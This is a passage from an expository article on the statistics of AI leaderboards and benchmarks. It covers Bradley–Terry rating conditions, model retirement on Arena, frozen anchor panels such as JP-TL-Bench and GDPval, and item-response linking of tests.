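The condition can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The ratings are finite if every model can be reached from every other by following the arrows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that connecting all the models through comparisons isn't enough. A new model that has met every other model and won every vote is connected to all of them, but no arrow leads to it. The likelihood keeps rising as the new model's assumed strength grows,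 so the best estimate is infinite. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that moving the zero point doesn't help. A tie does help, because counting it as half a win for each model creates arrows in both directions.

If no path leads from one model to another in either direction, the votes can't show which is stronger, because any win rate from 0% to 100% fits them equally well. A program that fits ratings step by step may still print a number when it reaches its step limit. Butler and Whelan suggest checking the paths before fitting the ratings. The number of steps in their method grows roughly with the cube of the number of models. For 243 models, that is about 14 million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

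A finite estimate can still be very imprecise. Suppose two generations of models each have tens of thousands of votes within the generation, but only ten votes compare one generation with the other, all on a single pair and split seven to three. Ford's condition holds, so the estimated gap between the generations is finite, but its standard error is about 120 points.

### Two simulations of retirement

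Singh and colleagues simulated two ways that retiring models could distort a leaderboard. In the first simulation, four models, A to D, competed on two types of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second, while C beat D 70% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first type of task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. When D retired halfway through, A and D ranked lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models stayed.

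The table below reproduces the effect with the same win rates, assuming each half contains only one type of task, a tie counts as half a win, and the available pairs meet equally often.

| Model | Rating if all four stay (A at 0) | Rating if D retires halfway (A at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −9 | +22 |
| C | −84 | −46 |
| D | −66 | −185 |

B keeps its 90% win rate against D and is never compared with D on the tasks where B would usually lose. Reweighting the battles so that every pair counts equally still leaves B first, because reweighting can't add the battles that D missed.

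Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one, but that ranking averages over old and new tasks. On the new tasks alone, the order would be A, D, B, C, so D would be the second-best model for today's users even though it ranks last after it is retired.

The second simulation has seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and 2,000 battles, whose outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model. When every model could meet every other, the fit recovered the true order. When each model could meet only some of the others, the fit put four of the seven in the wrong places. Singh and colleagues describe the comparisons in the second case as "sparse or disconnected", but these are different problems. If the comparisons are sparse but still meet Ford's condition, the ratings are noisy, and confidence intervals would show this. If there are no comparisons between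 two groups, their relative position is arbitrary.

Simulations like these show how retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorts Arena's, because the researchers chose the win rates and the missing comparisons. B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20%, a swing of about 620 rating points. In LMSYS's 2024 paper, GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B varied almost that much between film recommendations and Python games. But Arena's prompts cover many topics, and their mix changes gradually, so the average effect should be much smaller.

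Two tests on real data would be more informative. Arena could check Ford's condition on its full record of votes and report how many votes connect each generation to the next. It could also bring back a random sample of retired models for a few thousand new votes each, as it did with GPT-4, and compare their new ratings with their old ones.

### How many models retire

Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models on Arena, of which the site's code listed 47 as retired. They classed 205 as "silently deprecated" because these models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to 252. Some models may have had few battles without anyone deciding to retire them, because the site had a limited number of daily votes and showed new and leading models more often.

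By either measure, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models. In its reply to the paper, Arena disputed several other claims but not these counts, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) approach retirement by removing influential models from the data and refitting the ratings. They report that this can reorder much of a leaderboard. But their test deletes every battle involving a removed model, whereas Arena keeps counting the old battles of retired models. The test is closer to what would happen if Arena stopped counting those battles.

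When Singh and colleagues did their study, Arena's rule allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. The researchers pointed out that the "and/or" made it impossible to tell whether one condition was enough. Many models were also free to use on Arena, so it wasn't clear which prices counted.

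The April 2026 policy gives Arena more freedom to retire models. Arena reserves the right to do so and gives example reasons, including a newer model in the same series, cheaper and better alternatives, or the loss of public access. One newer model is enough, and there is no minimum number of votes. Arena also now publishes a list of every model retired from battles. A developer must keep a newly listed model available for at least 30 days, which leaves little time for it to battle models from later generations.

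Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately, once their ratings have settled. This would treat the groups more evenly, but it wouldn't guarantee enough comparisons to link the ratings of older and newer models. The site also needs to keep some models long enough to be compared with both their predecessors and their successors.

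### Small errors over sixteen generations

Suppose a leaderboard has run for 17 generations of models, and each generation has met only the ones immediately before and after it. To compare the first generation with the last, the fit has to add up 16 gaps. If each estimated gap has an independent standard error of five points, the standard error of the total is

5 × √16 = 20 points

The errors partly cancel because some gaps come out too large and others too small. But if every gap has a bias of two points in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the total is off by

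2 × 16 = 32 points

Reducing the standard error to five points takes about 4,900 votes per link between closely matched models. Four times as many votes would reduce the total standard error from 20 points to 10, but the bias would still be 32 points.

Misclicks can easily cause a bias of two points. Suppose each generation is 50 points stronger than the last, so it should win 57.1% of their comparisons. If 2% of voters misclick, the observed win rate falls to 56.9%, which implies a gap of only 48 points. Over 16 generations, the measured progress is 768 points instead of 800. No single comparison would reveal the error, since it is much smaller than each link's standard error. Finding it requires direct comparisons between generations that are further apart. A few that skip three or four generations are a better check than one across all 800 points, which misclicks would badly distort.

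Chess ratings are also hard to compare across eras. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014, and people disagree about how much of the difference is inflation rather than stronger play. The two never played each other, so only a long chain of other players connects their ratings. Chess players also exchange points after every game, so improving newcomers can take points from established players, and retiring players take theirs out of the pool. Arena avoids this exchange of points by estimating all the strengths together, but it also relies on chains of opponents. Unlike chess, it can compare some models from different eras directly, because an open-weight model from 2023 can still answer today's prompts.

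### What Arena changed in 2025 and 2026

Arena's public changelog lists several changes that could move a model's score even if the model stays the same. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from direct chats, in which a person normally talks to one model of their choice. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena warned that the new votes come with earlier conversation as context and involve longer, harder requests and more coding. It also planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so votes cast months earlier could still shift scores.

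Arena found two biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same developer as the earlier replies in the conversation. It corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. With a natural coding of the two terms, the formula becomes

log odds that the left model wins = a − b + u·D + v·S

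Here a and b are the strengths of the left and right models, and D is 1 for a battle from a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if only the left model shares a developer with the earlier replies, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates u and v together with the strengths. Butler and Whelan describe the same technique for home advantage in sports, where an extra term keeps a team from looking stronger just because it played more home games.

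The correction for the left side probably matters less, because that bias mostly cancels if each model appears equally often on both sides. The advantage for models from the same developer wouldn't cancel, because a developer whose models are popular in direct chats would benefit from it more often. But a single value of v assumes that the advantage is the same for every developer, and LMArena's study from the previous year found that models differed considerably in how they responded to context from other families.

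The two terms leave another difference uncorrected. Arena doesn't use direct-chat battles in which the person skips the vote, so all the remaining votes have a winner. Suppose that in ordinary battles between two models, 42% of voters prefer the first, 28% prefer the second and 30% call it a tie. Counting ties as half a win gives the first model 57%, a lead of 49 rating points. If the people who would have called it a tie skip the vote instead, the first model wins 60% and leads by 70 points, although nobody's preferences have changed.

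In July 2026, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward. The model had been on the search leaderboard since 15 June and on the other three since 10 June. Arena's changelog gives no reason for the change. Anyone charting the model's score over time should treat 12 July, the date of the changelog entry, as a break in the series.

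The following month, Arena stopped using an outside hosting company for two versions of the image model Cosmos3-Super and updated their scores to reflect the developer's own service. It had earlier listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because their hosting differed. Separate entries let readers see whether the host affects the score, which they can't do once a new score replaces the old one.

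Arena also redefined some scores that don't come from votes. Its leaderboard for AI agents includes a Steerability score, based on how models respond when users correct them. Until September 2026, the score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a correction. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none got no credit.

Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight of them when corrected, while another makes two and fixes one. The old score would have given the first 80% and the second 50%, even though the second needed far fewer corrections. The new score includes every turn that can be judged, so getting things right the first time now counts, and repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than a single one. Arena said the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, an advantage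 the old score missed, so a jump in their Steerability scores in September doesn't mean they suddenly became easier to steer.

The score for using the command line had a similar flaw. It measured how quickly a model recovered from errors, so a model that made none got no credit. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command and began detecting failures with a model judge instead of fixed rules. Because Arena made both changes at once, readers can't tell from a new score alone which one moved a model up or down. Arena promised to publish recalculated past scores for both measures, which will let readers follow a model under the new definition instead of combining scores from two different ones.

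### Rank spread

A model's rank can fall even if its rating doesn't. If ten stronger models enter, a model in fifth place drops to fifteenth, with no change in its strength or in its win rate against any existing opponent.

In a post that LMArena dates to 14 November 2025, Arena introduced the rank spread, a range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold. It depends on the models' confidence intervals:

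- The best rank is one plus the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

The best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom of theirs. The worst rank assumes the opposite. Here is an example with three models:

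| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1495 to 1505 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1492 | 1484 to 1500 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1480 | 1474 to 1486 | 2 to 3 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, A and C are tied, because either could be second. But A's whole interval is above C's, so the votes clearly favor A. Both can reach second place only because B's position is uncertain, and they can't both be second at once. The estimated gap between two models and its standard error are the right basis for deciding whether they differ. The rank spread only shows how much a model's place in the list could vary.

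The rank spread covers only the uncertainty in the confidence intervals, which comes from the limited number of votes. More votes narrow the spread even if the prompts have changed, the host has altered the model, or every link to an older generation of models is off by two points.

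## Frozen panels and how to replace them

An evaluator can keep scores comparable from year to year by freezing the panel. An anchor set is a panel of several models frozen under a version number. The evaluator compares candidates only with the anchors, so a new candidate can't change another candidate's score.

To freeze a panel, the evaluator has to keep the anchors' answers, the prompts, the judge with its instructions and settings, and the code that turns verdicts into scores, as well as the list of model names. The stored answers matter because models with the same name can behave very differently. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, lists two releases of the small model Phi-4. Microsoft's release scores 4.16 out of 10 for translation into Japanese, and a copy repackaged by the company Unsloth scores 8.70, a gap of about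 400 rating points. Someone who reran "Phi-4" from the wrong source would have a different anchor.

### Twenty anchors for Japanese translation

Lin and Lensenmayer, who build translation models at Shisa.AI, needed a test that could separate good translations from slightly better ones. The usual automatic metric, COMET, barely distinguished GPT-4o (0.909) from a specialized model with only 350 million parameters (0.889). When a model judge graded 200 translations from each, it rated 64% of GPT-4o's as perfect but only 39.5% of the small model's.

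They started with translations and comparisons from nearly 200 models and picked 20 of the models by hand as anchors. They aimed for win rates about five percentage points apart, from roughly 2% to 96%, and for models that translate about equally well in both directions. The actual gaps vary from 1 to 14 percentage points, but this does little harm. The widest gap is about 230 rating points, so a candidate in the middle of it is only about 115 points from the anchor on either side.

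The test has 70 items to translate, 34 into Japanese and 36 into English. They include a student's account of a first day at school, dialogue from an action game and the opening of a notoriously difficult detective novel. The candidate translates all 70, and the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each translation with the 20 stored translations of the same item, for a total of 1,400 judgments. A fixed random seed determines which translation comes first, and the judge sees each pair in only one order.

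The scoring code then adds these 1,400 verdicts to about 14,000 stored verdicts between the anchors and fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the combined data. It does this separately for each candidate. The candidate's strength, θ, becomes a score from 0 to 10:

LT = 10 / (1 + e^−(θ − m))

Here m is the average strength of the 21 models in the fit. A candidate of average strength scores 5.

Judging costs $6.59 per candidate at late-2025 prices, and an evaluation usually takes 10 to 30 minutes, so a developer can test every new checkpoint. Comparing each checkpoint with all the earlier ones would cost more with each new checkpoint.

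Readers can use the version number to tell which scores they can compare. A patch, such as 1.0.1, may correct errors or fill in missing judgments but keeps the same anchors. A minor version, such as 1.1, may change some anchors but keeps the scale roughly the same. A major version, such as 2.0, has a new panel, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier versions.

### How stable the scores are

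Lin and Lensenmayer say that scores are stable as long as the anchor set, the judge and its settings, and the scoring code stay the same. They are right in the sense they intend, because no other candidate's results enter the fit, but a stable score can still give readers little information.

The strongest anchor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already scores 9.94. The table shows what stronger candidates would score, assuming the published anchor strengths are exact and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

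| Candidate's strength | LT score | Expected losses in 1,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.92 | 88 |
| 100 points stronger | 9.96 | 58 |
| 200 points stronger | 9.97 | 37 |
| 400 points stronger | 9.99 | 13 |

Near the top of the scale, an improvement of 200 rating points raises the score by only 0.05, compared with 2.5 for a candidate that starts at 5. Reporting θ would avoid this compression, but it wouldn't restore the information lost at wide rating gaps. The standard error of θ grows from about 23 rating points in the first row to about 50 in the last. Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the benchmark are already in this range, at 9.99 into Japanese and 9.98 into English.

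The formula also scores candidates slightly lower than anchors of equal strength. The published anchor scores come from a fit of the 20 anchors alone, centred on their average. A candidate's fit includes the candidate in the average, which moves the centre a twenty-first of the way towards the candidate. GPT-4o scores 9.12 as an anchor, but a candidate of the same strength would score 9.03. This doesn't affect the order of the candidates, and always using the anchors' average as the centre would remove the discrepancy.

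An anchor's win rate is not comparable with a candidate's either, because an anchor is never compared with itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro wins 96% of its comparisons with the other 19 anchors. An equally strong candidate would also be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro and would win about 94% overall.

A more serious concern is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the second-ranked anchor. If it favors its own translations, most candidates lose a few extra comparisons and their order hardly changes, but a candidate from the Gemini family may benefit. The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where the two Gemini anchors provide more than half of the information about a candidate's strength, so a Gemini judge compares strong candidates from other companies mostly with Gemini models.

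Lin and Lensenmayer report that bilingual reviewers also preferred the Gemini translations in spot checks, which makes it less likely that the judge's bias explains the ranking. They suggest using an outside judge for Gemini candidates. But those scores would be comparable with the rest only if the new judge also repeated the comparisons between anchors, which would cost about $66.

The 1,400 judgments also provide less evidence than 1,400 independent ones would, because they all come from 70 translations. A candidate that returns nothing for one item loses 20 comparisons at once. The standard errors above treat the judgments as independent, so they are too small.

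### Moving to a new panel

Every frozen panel eventually becomes too weak for the candidates people care about. The evaluator can then build a new one, but needs a way to convert the old scores. The usual method is to score some models on both panels and see how far their scores shift. (Shared test items can serve the same purpose.)

Suppose four models have scores on both panels, in rating points, and each score has a standard error of five points.

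| Shared model | Old panel | New panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1080 | 1126 | +46 |
| Q | 1190 | 1225 | +35 |
| R | 1260 | 1302 | +42 |
| S | 1310 | 1411 | +101 |

The average difference is 56 points, but it doesn't describe any of the four models. P, Q and R all shifted by about 41 points. Each difference has a standard error of about seven points, so the variation among these three is no larger than chance would produce. S gained 60 points more than the others, which is over seven standard errors, so something about S has changed.

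If the evaluator collected new answers from S, the developer may have updated S since the old ones were collected. Scoring S's stored answers on the new panel would test this. If the old answers score about 1351, the model has changed. If they also score about 1411, the difference comes from the new panel or judge, perhaps because the judge favours S's style. The evaluator should then check whether other models with that style have gained too, since a shift of 41 points would be wrong for them.

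Leaving S out gives a shift of 41 points. An old model with 1250 points would then have 1291 on the new scale, instead of the 1306 implied by the four-model average. The rule for leaving models out should be set before anyone sees the results. With only four shared models, if two moved in the same direction, it would be impossible to tell which pair gave the right shift.

The linking error is the uncertainty in the shift. Here it is 7.1 / √3, or about four points. If S stayed in, the spread of the four differences would imply a linking error of about 15 points. The evaluator should publish the linking error because it affects every converted score in the same direction. When one old model is compared with one new one, the linking error raises the standard error of the gap only from 7.1 to 8.2 points. When the averages of 20 old and 20 new models are compared, it raises the standard error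 from 1.6 to 4.4 points, and adding more models to the averages doesn't reduce the linking error.

A move like this is cheap for a benchmark the size of JP-TL-Bench. At the same prices, comparing 20 new anchors with each other on 70 items would cost about $63, and scoring ten existing models against them would cost another $66. If any of the shared models lack scores on the old panel, the evaluator must make the move while the old judge is still available.

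### A constant shift or a joint refit

Adding 41 points to every old score assumes that the two scales differ only in their zero point, but one may also be stretched. A judge that makes fewer random errors produces more lopsided results, which widens the gaps between models. The difference between a model's two scores would then grow with its strength, and the conversion would need a slope as well as a shift.

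P, Q and R are too close together to show whether the scale has stretched. The standard error of a slope estimated from them is five or six percent, so a 10% stretch could easily go unnoticed. It would cause an error of 30 points for a model 300 points above their average. The shared models should therefore cover the range in which people will compare old and new scores, without being so weak or strong that one of the panels can hardly measure them.

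The alternative is a joint refit, which pools the comparisons from both panels and estimates all the strengths together. This uses more of the data, especially if some old anchors were also compared directly with the new ones. But it changes scores that people have already cited, and it assumes that a shared model has the same strength in both sets of comparisons.

That assumption fails for S. If every score in the table is equally precise, a least-squares joint fit gives the same 56-point shift as the simple average and places S between its two results. The joint fit also doesn't show the four separate differences that exposed the problem. An evaluator can fit the panels separately, look for any model whose difference stands out, and then refit jointly with the old and new versions of S entered as two models.

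A constant shift is easier to explain and keeps the published gaps between old models. A joint refit is more precise if the shared models agree and the judge has stayed the same. If the judge has changed, a joint refit pools verdicts from both judges, so its scores reflect an average standard that neither judge applied.

### Professionals as the fixed point

A panel can also include work by people. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its tasks are built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. As in the Remote Labor Index, the baseline is a person's work, stored as a file, so it can't change or go out of service as a model can.

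In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. Readers can no longer simply update that result from published scores. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score. The most current public ranking is GDPval-AA, in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compares models with each other on the 220 public tasks.

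As of late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Their confidence intervals extend about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830.

These scores don't show how far the models are from professionals. When version 2 appeared in June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the scale so that expert work stood near 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its maximum effort setting, at 1600. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes only matches between models, judged by a panel of three models. If 1000 still represented a professional, Opus 5.5's rating would imply that it wins 99.3% of comparisons with one. That win rate would need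 testing, especially because an estimate across so wide a rating gap depends heavily on the shape of the rating curve.

The anchor's exact version matters too. Artificial Analysis also lists "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017", an October release, at 1746 points. Anyone who mistook it for the anchor would misread every score by 146 points.

Artificial Analysis freezes scores instead of the panel for AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. When a model joins the firm's Intelligence Index, the firm fixes the rating it uses for that model in the index. This keeps published index scores steady, but a model that joins in March and one that joins in September have ratings from different pools. The effect on the index is small. A drift of 40 rating points changes a model's normalized Briefcase score by two percentage points, which changes the index by 0.3 points because the test has a weight of 15%.

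OpenAI still uses GDPval to study demand for its models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that use of frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where a new model improved more on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so this is weak evidence that gains on GDPval predict growth in use.

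### Ratings from programming contests

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, offers a much larger human panel. Its contestants already have ratings, and their results stay on record after a contest ends. A researcher can give a model the same problems, find where it would have placed, and look for the rating that predicts that place:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ) / 400))

Here m is the model's place, r is its rating and rᵢ is the rating of contestant i. Each term is the chance that contestant i beats the model. If 1,000 contestants are all rated 1500, a model that finishes 100th gets a rating of 1882, and one that finishes 200th gets 1741.

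A model's rating depends on choices that many reports leave out. DeepSeek first rated its R1 model 2029 and later rated the same version 1530. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) used five models and recent contests to test three possible causes of such differences.

One cause is the order in which a model submits its solutions. Researchers often let a model write several solutions to each problem. Codeforces penalizes failed attempts before a correct one, so the same solutions rank higher if a correct one goes first. Zheng and colleagues compared the best order with the worst and found a difference of up to 394 points in a single contest. The difference was typically much smaller, averaging 17 points for DeepSeek V3.1 with three solutions per problem and 70 with nine.

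The choice of contest seemed to matter more. Codeforces has four divisions, from Division 1, the hardest, to Division 4, the easiest. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. One likely reason it did worse in the easier division is that many contestants solve nearly everything in an easy contest, so missing a single problem can drop a model hundreds of places.

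But each average covers only two contests, and chance alone can produce swings of this size. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its two ratings differed by 1,348 points. Even averages over eight contests were unstable for some models. MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. The study therefore shows that the choice of contests can change a rating greatly, but not how much of the 1,122 points comes from the division.

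Freezing this panel requires more than fixing the people's results. Each contest has different opponents and problems, so researchers who want comparable ratings need to use the same contests, number of attempts and submission order, and average several runs.

### Chess engines as a ladder

Chess programs seem ideal as anchors because anyone can run the same version years later. The engine Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20, and at lower levels it is programmed to pick weaker moves more often. Its developers estimate an Elo rating of about 1320 for level 0, 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5.

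These ratings apply to the conditions under which the developers measured them. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) points out that they depend on the hardware, the engine's version, its memory and the time allowed per move. A language model that draws with level 3 on a slow laptop therefore doesn't necessarily play at the official rating for level 3.

Frisoni and colleagues surveyed how researchers rate language models that play chess. Five of the 12 papers estimated a rating, and no two used the same method. One calculated Elo ratings from 1,000 games against each of levels 0 to 5. Another used 100 games against each of levels 1, 3 and 5, after using bots with known ratings to calibrate those levels on the chess site Lichess. A third used 100 games against each of levels 0 to 2. A fourth had its model play about 150 games against people on Lichess, and also ran a tournament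 against other programs. The fifth used 1,000 games against a single model from the fourth paper.

A rating of 1800 from one of these papers can't be compared with 1800 from another. The Lichess scale comes from its own pool of players, and the official Stockfish ratings come from games between versions of the engine. Converting between them, like replacing any other panel, would require rating several players on both scales and checking that the differences between players agree.

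The rules of a match also affect the result. In the tests by Frisoni and colleagues, a model loses immediately if it proposes an illegal move. Their model scored 69.7% against level 0 under this rule. When they restricted its choices to legal moves, it scored 78.1%, equivalent to a gain of about 76 rating points. Either rule is reasonable, but a paper that allows retries or supplies a list of legal moves measures something different from one that doesn't.

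Their own protocol shows how to make an engine a more stable reference. They specify the version, Stockfish 16.1, and limit it to 100,000 positions per move instead of a number of seconds, so a faster computer doesn't make it stronger. But they use the official Elo ratings for levels 0 to 5, which come from different conditions. Another team could avoid this mismatch by using the same version, limit and rules, and comparing percentage scores against each level instead of Elo ratings.

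## Linking scores through shared test items

Shared questions can link two tests that have answer keys, even if no model took both, just as shared models can link two panels. The methods come from education, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests. *AI Measurement Science*, from the AIMS Lab at Stanford, describes how psychologists developed them to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, and criticizes most AI benchmarks for lacking anything similar.

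### The question as an opponent

The simplest item response model gives each candidate an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(candidate solves item) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The Rasch model, which psychometricians also call the one-parameter model, is the Bradley–Terry formula with a test item in place of the second model. Solving the item counts as a win and failing it as a loss. A candidate rated 400 points above an item solves it ten times for every failure. Chess puzzles get their ratings in much the same way.

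The two-parameter model also gives each item a slope, a:

P(candidate solves item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A steep item separates candidates sharply near its difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere, while a shallow item separates them less well but over a wider range. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's index of AI capabilities, treats whole benchmarks as items and gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale.

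| Model's capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

Once the difficulties are known, candidates who took different tests can be compared. Suppose candidate A takes a test with 500 items of difficulty 0 and 500 of difficulty 2, and solves 450 of the 1,000. Candidate B takes a test with 1,000 items of difficulty 2 and solves 300. Under the one-parameter model, the best estimate of A's ability is the value that predicts its total:

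500 / (1 + e^(−θ)) + 500 / (1 + e^(2 − θ)) = 450

A's ability is about 0.75, and B's is 2 + ln(300 / 700), or about 1.15. B is therefore stronger by 0.41, or 71 rating points, despite its lower percentage score. The difference is about four standard errors.

### Why difficulty shouldn't depend on the panel, and why it does

The one-parameter model has a property that makes this possible. Take two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂, and look only at the models that solve exactly one of them. The odds that a model solved the first and not the second are

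e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

The ability θ cancels out. If the second item is harder by 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for both weak and strong models, so any panel should give the same gap in difficulty.

A panel whose abilities are badly matched to the items still gives a less precise comparison of the items' difficulties. If two items have difficulties of 0 and 2, 61% of models with an ability of 1 solve exactly one of them, but only 5% of models with an ability of −3 do. Models that solve both items or neither add no information to the comparison.

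The cancellation also fails when items have different slopes. On Epoch's figures, ARC-AGI would be harder than WeirdML for a panel of models at 140 and easier for a panel at 150. Fitting a one-parameter model to each panel separately would therefore put the two benchmarks in opposite orders of difficulty. The two-parameter model can describe both panels correctly, but only if the slopes are estimated from models with a wide enough range of abilities.

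The worst case is an item that every panel model fails, because its difficulty has no finite estimate. Ford found the same problem in 1957 with players who win every game, and such an item has in effect beaten every model. Items that almost every model fails are nearly as bad. The table assumes a one-parameter item response model and a panel of 50 independent models, all with an ability of 0.

| Panel models that solve the item | Estimated difficulty | Standard error |
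|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 of 50 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| 1 of 50 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0 of 50 | infinite | none |

If an item's slope is unknown, even a large panel may not determine its difficulty. If models with an ability of 0 solve an item 2% of the time, its difficulty could be 3.9 with a slope of 1 or 1.9 with a slope of 2. Only results from stronger models can distinguish these two cases. Many programs add a penalty or a prior that pulls estimates towards ordinary values, so they may still report a difficulty for an item that no model solved, but that number comes from the penalty or prior.

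Task difficulty can also be measured using people instead of a panel of models, which gives a scale that doesn't change with the panel. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task takes a human, and reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well human time measures difficulty by fitting an item response model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

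### Equating two tests

Suppose an evaluator calibrates one test on a panel of older models and another on a panel of newer ones. Each calibration sets its own panel's average ability to 0 and standard deviation to 1, so a score of 0.5 represents a different level of ability on each test. Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, the standard textbook, covers this situation in detail. The usual solution is to include some of the same items in both tests.

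If the model holds, the two scales differ only by a stretch A and a shift B:

old value = A × new value + B

The same constants A and B convert abilities and difficulties from the new scale to the old one, and slopes are divided by A. Mean–sigma linking calculates A and B from the common items' difficulties on the two scales. A is the standard deviation of the old difficulties divided by that of the new ones, and B is the mean of the old difficulties minus A times the mean of the new ones.

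| Common item | Difficulty, old calibration | Difficulty, new calibration | New difficulty converted to the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.55 |

The old difficulties average 1.2 and the new ones −0.4. The items look easier in the new calibration because the models used in it are stronger. The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.79, so B is 1.2 + 0.79 × 0.4, or 1.52. A candidate with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 0.79 × 0.5 + 1.52, or 1.91, on the old scale.

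Mean–sigma linking gives every common item the same influence, including items whose difficulty is poorly known. It also uses only the difficulties, even though quite different pairs of slope and difficulty can predict nearly the same results for the models that took the test. Characteristic-curve linking avoids this by comparing expected scores. It sums the expected scores on the common items at each ability level, which gives one curve per calibration, and then finds the A and B that bring the two curves closest together. Large errors in an item's parameters do little harm if its curve is accurate at the candidates' ability levels.

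Joint calibration fits all the responses to both tests at once, treating responses to items a model was not given as missing. It uses the data more fully and needs no separate conversion. However, like a joint refit of two panels, it assumes that nothing shared has changed, and it can hide any change that has occurred.

### Items that have become easier

We can add a sixth common item to the example, with an old difficulty of 1.8. Its solution has since appeared on many websites, and the newer models learned it in training. The item's new difficulty should be about 0.4, but the calibration gives −1.7.

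If the evaluator keeps this item, A falls to 0.75 and B rises to 1.76. The new candidate's ability on the old scale goes from 1.91 to 2.13, and the new panel's average rises by 0.24, or about 42 rating points. One leaked item in six adds this much to the new generation's apparent progress, because the calculation doesn't separate an easier item from a better panel and so counts part of the leak's effect as improvement in the models.

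The item is easy to spot in this case because the line based on the other five items predicts an old difficulty of 0.17 for it, but the actual figure is 1.8. The evaluator should leave the suspect item out when computing that prediction, because an outlier pulls the line towards itself. Including it raises the prediction to 0.49 and makes the other items look slightly wrong too.

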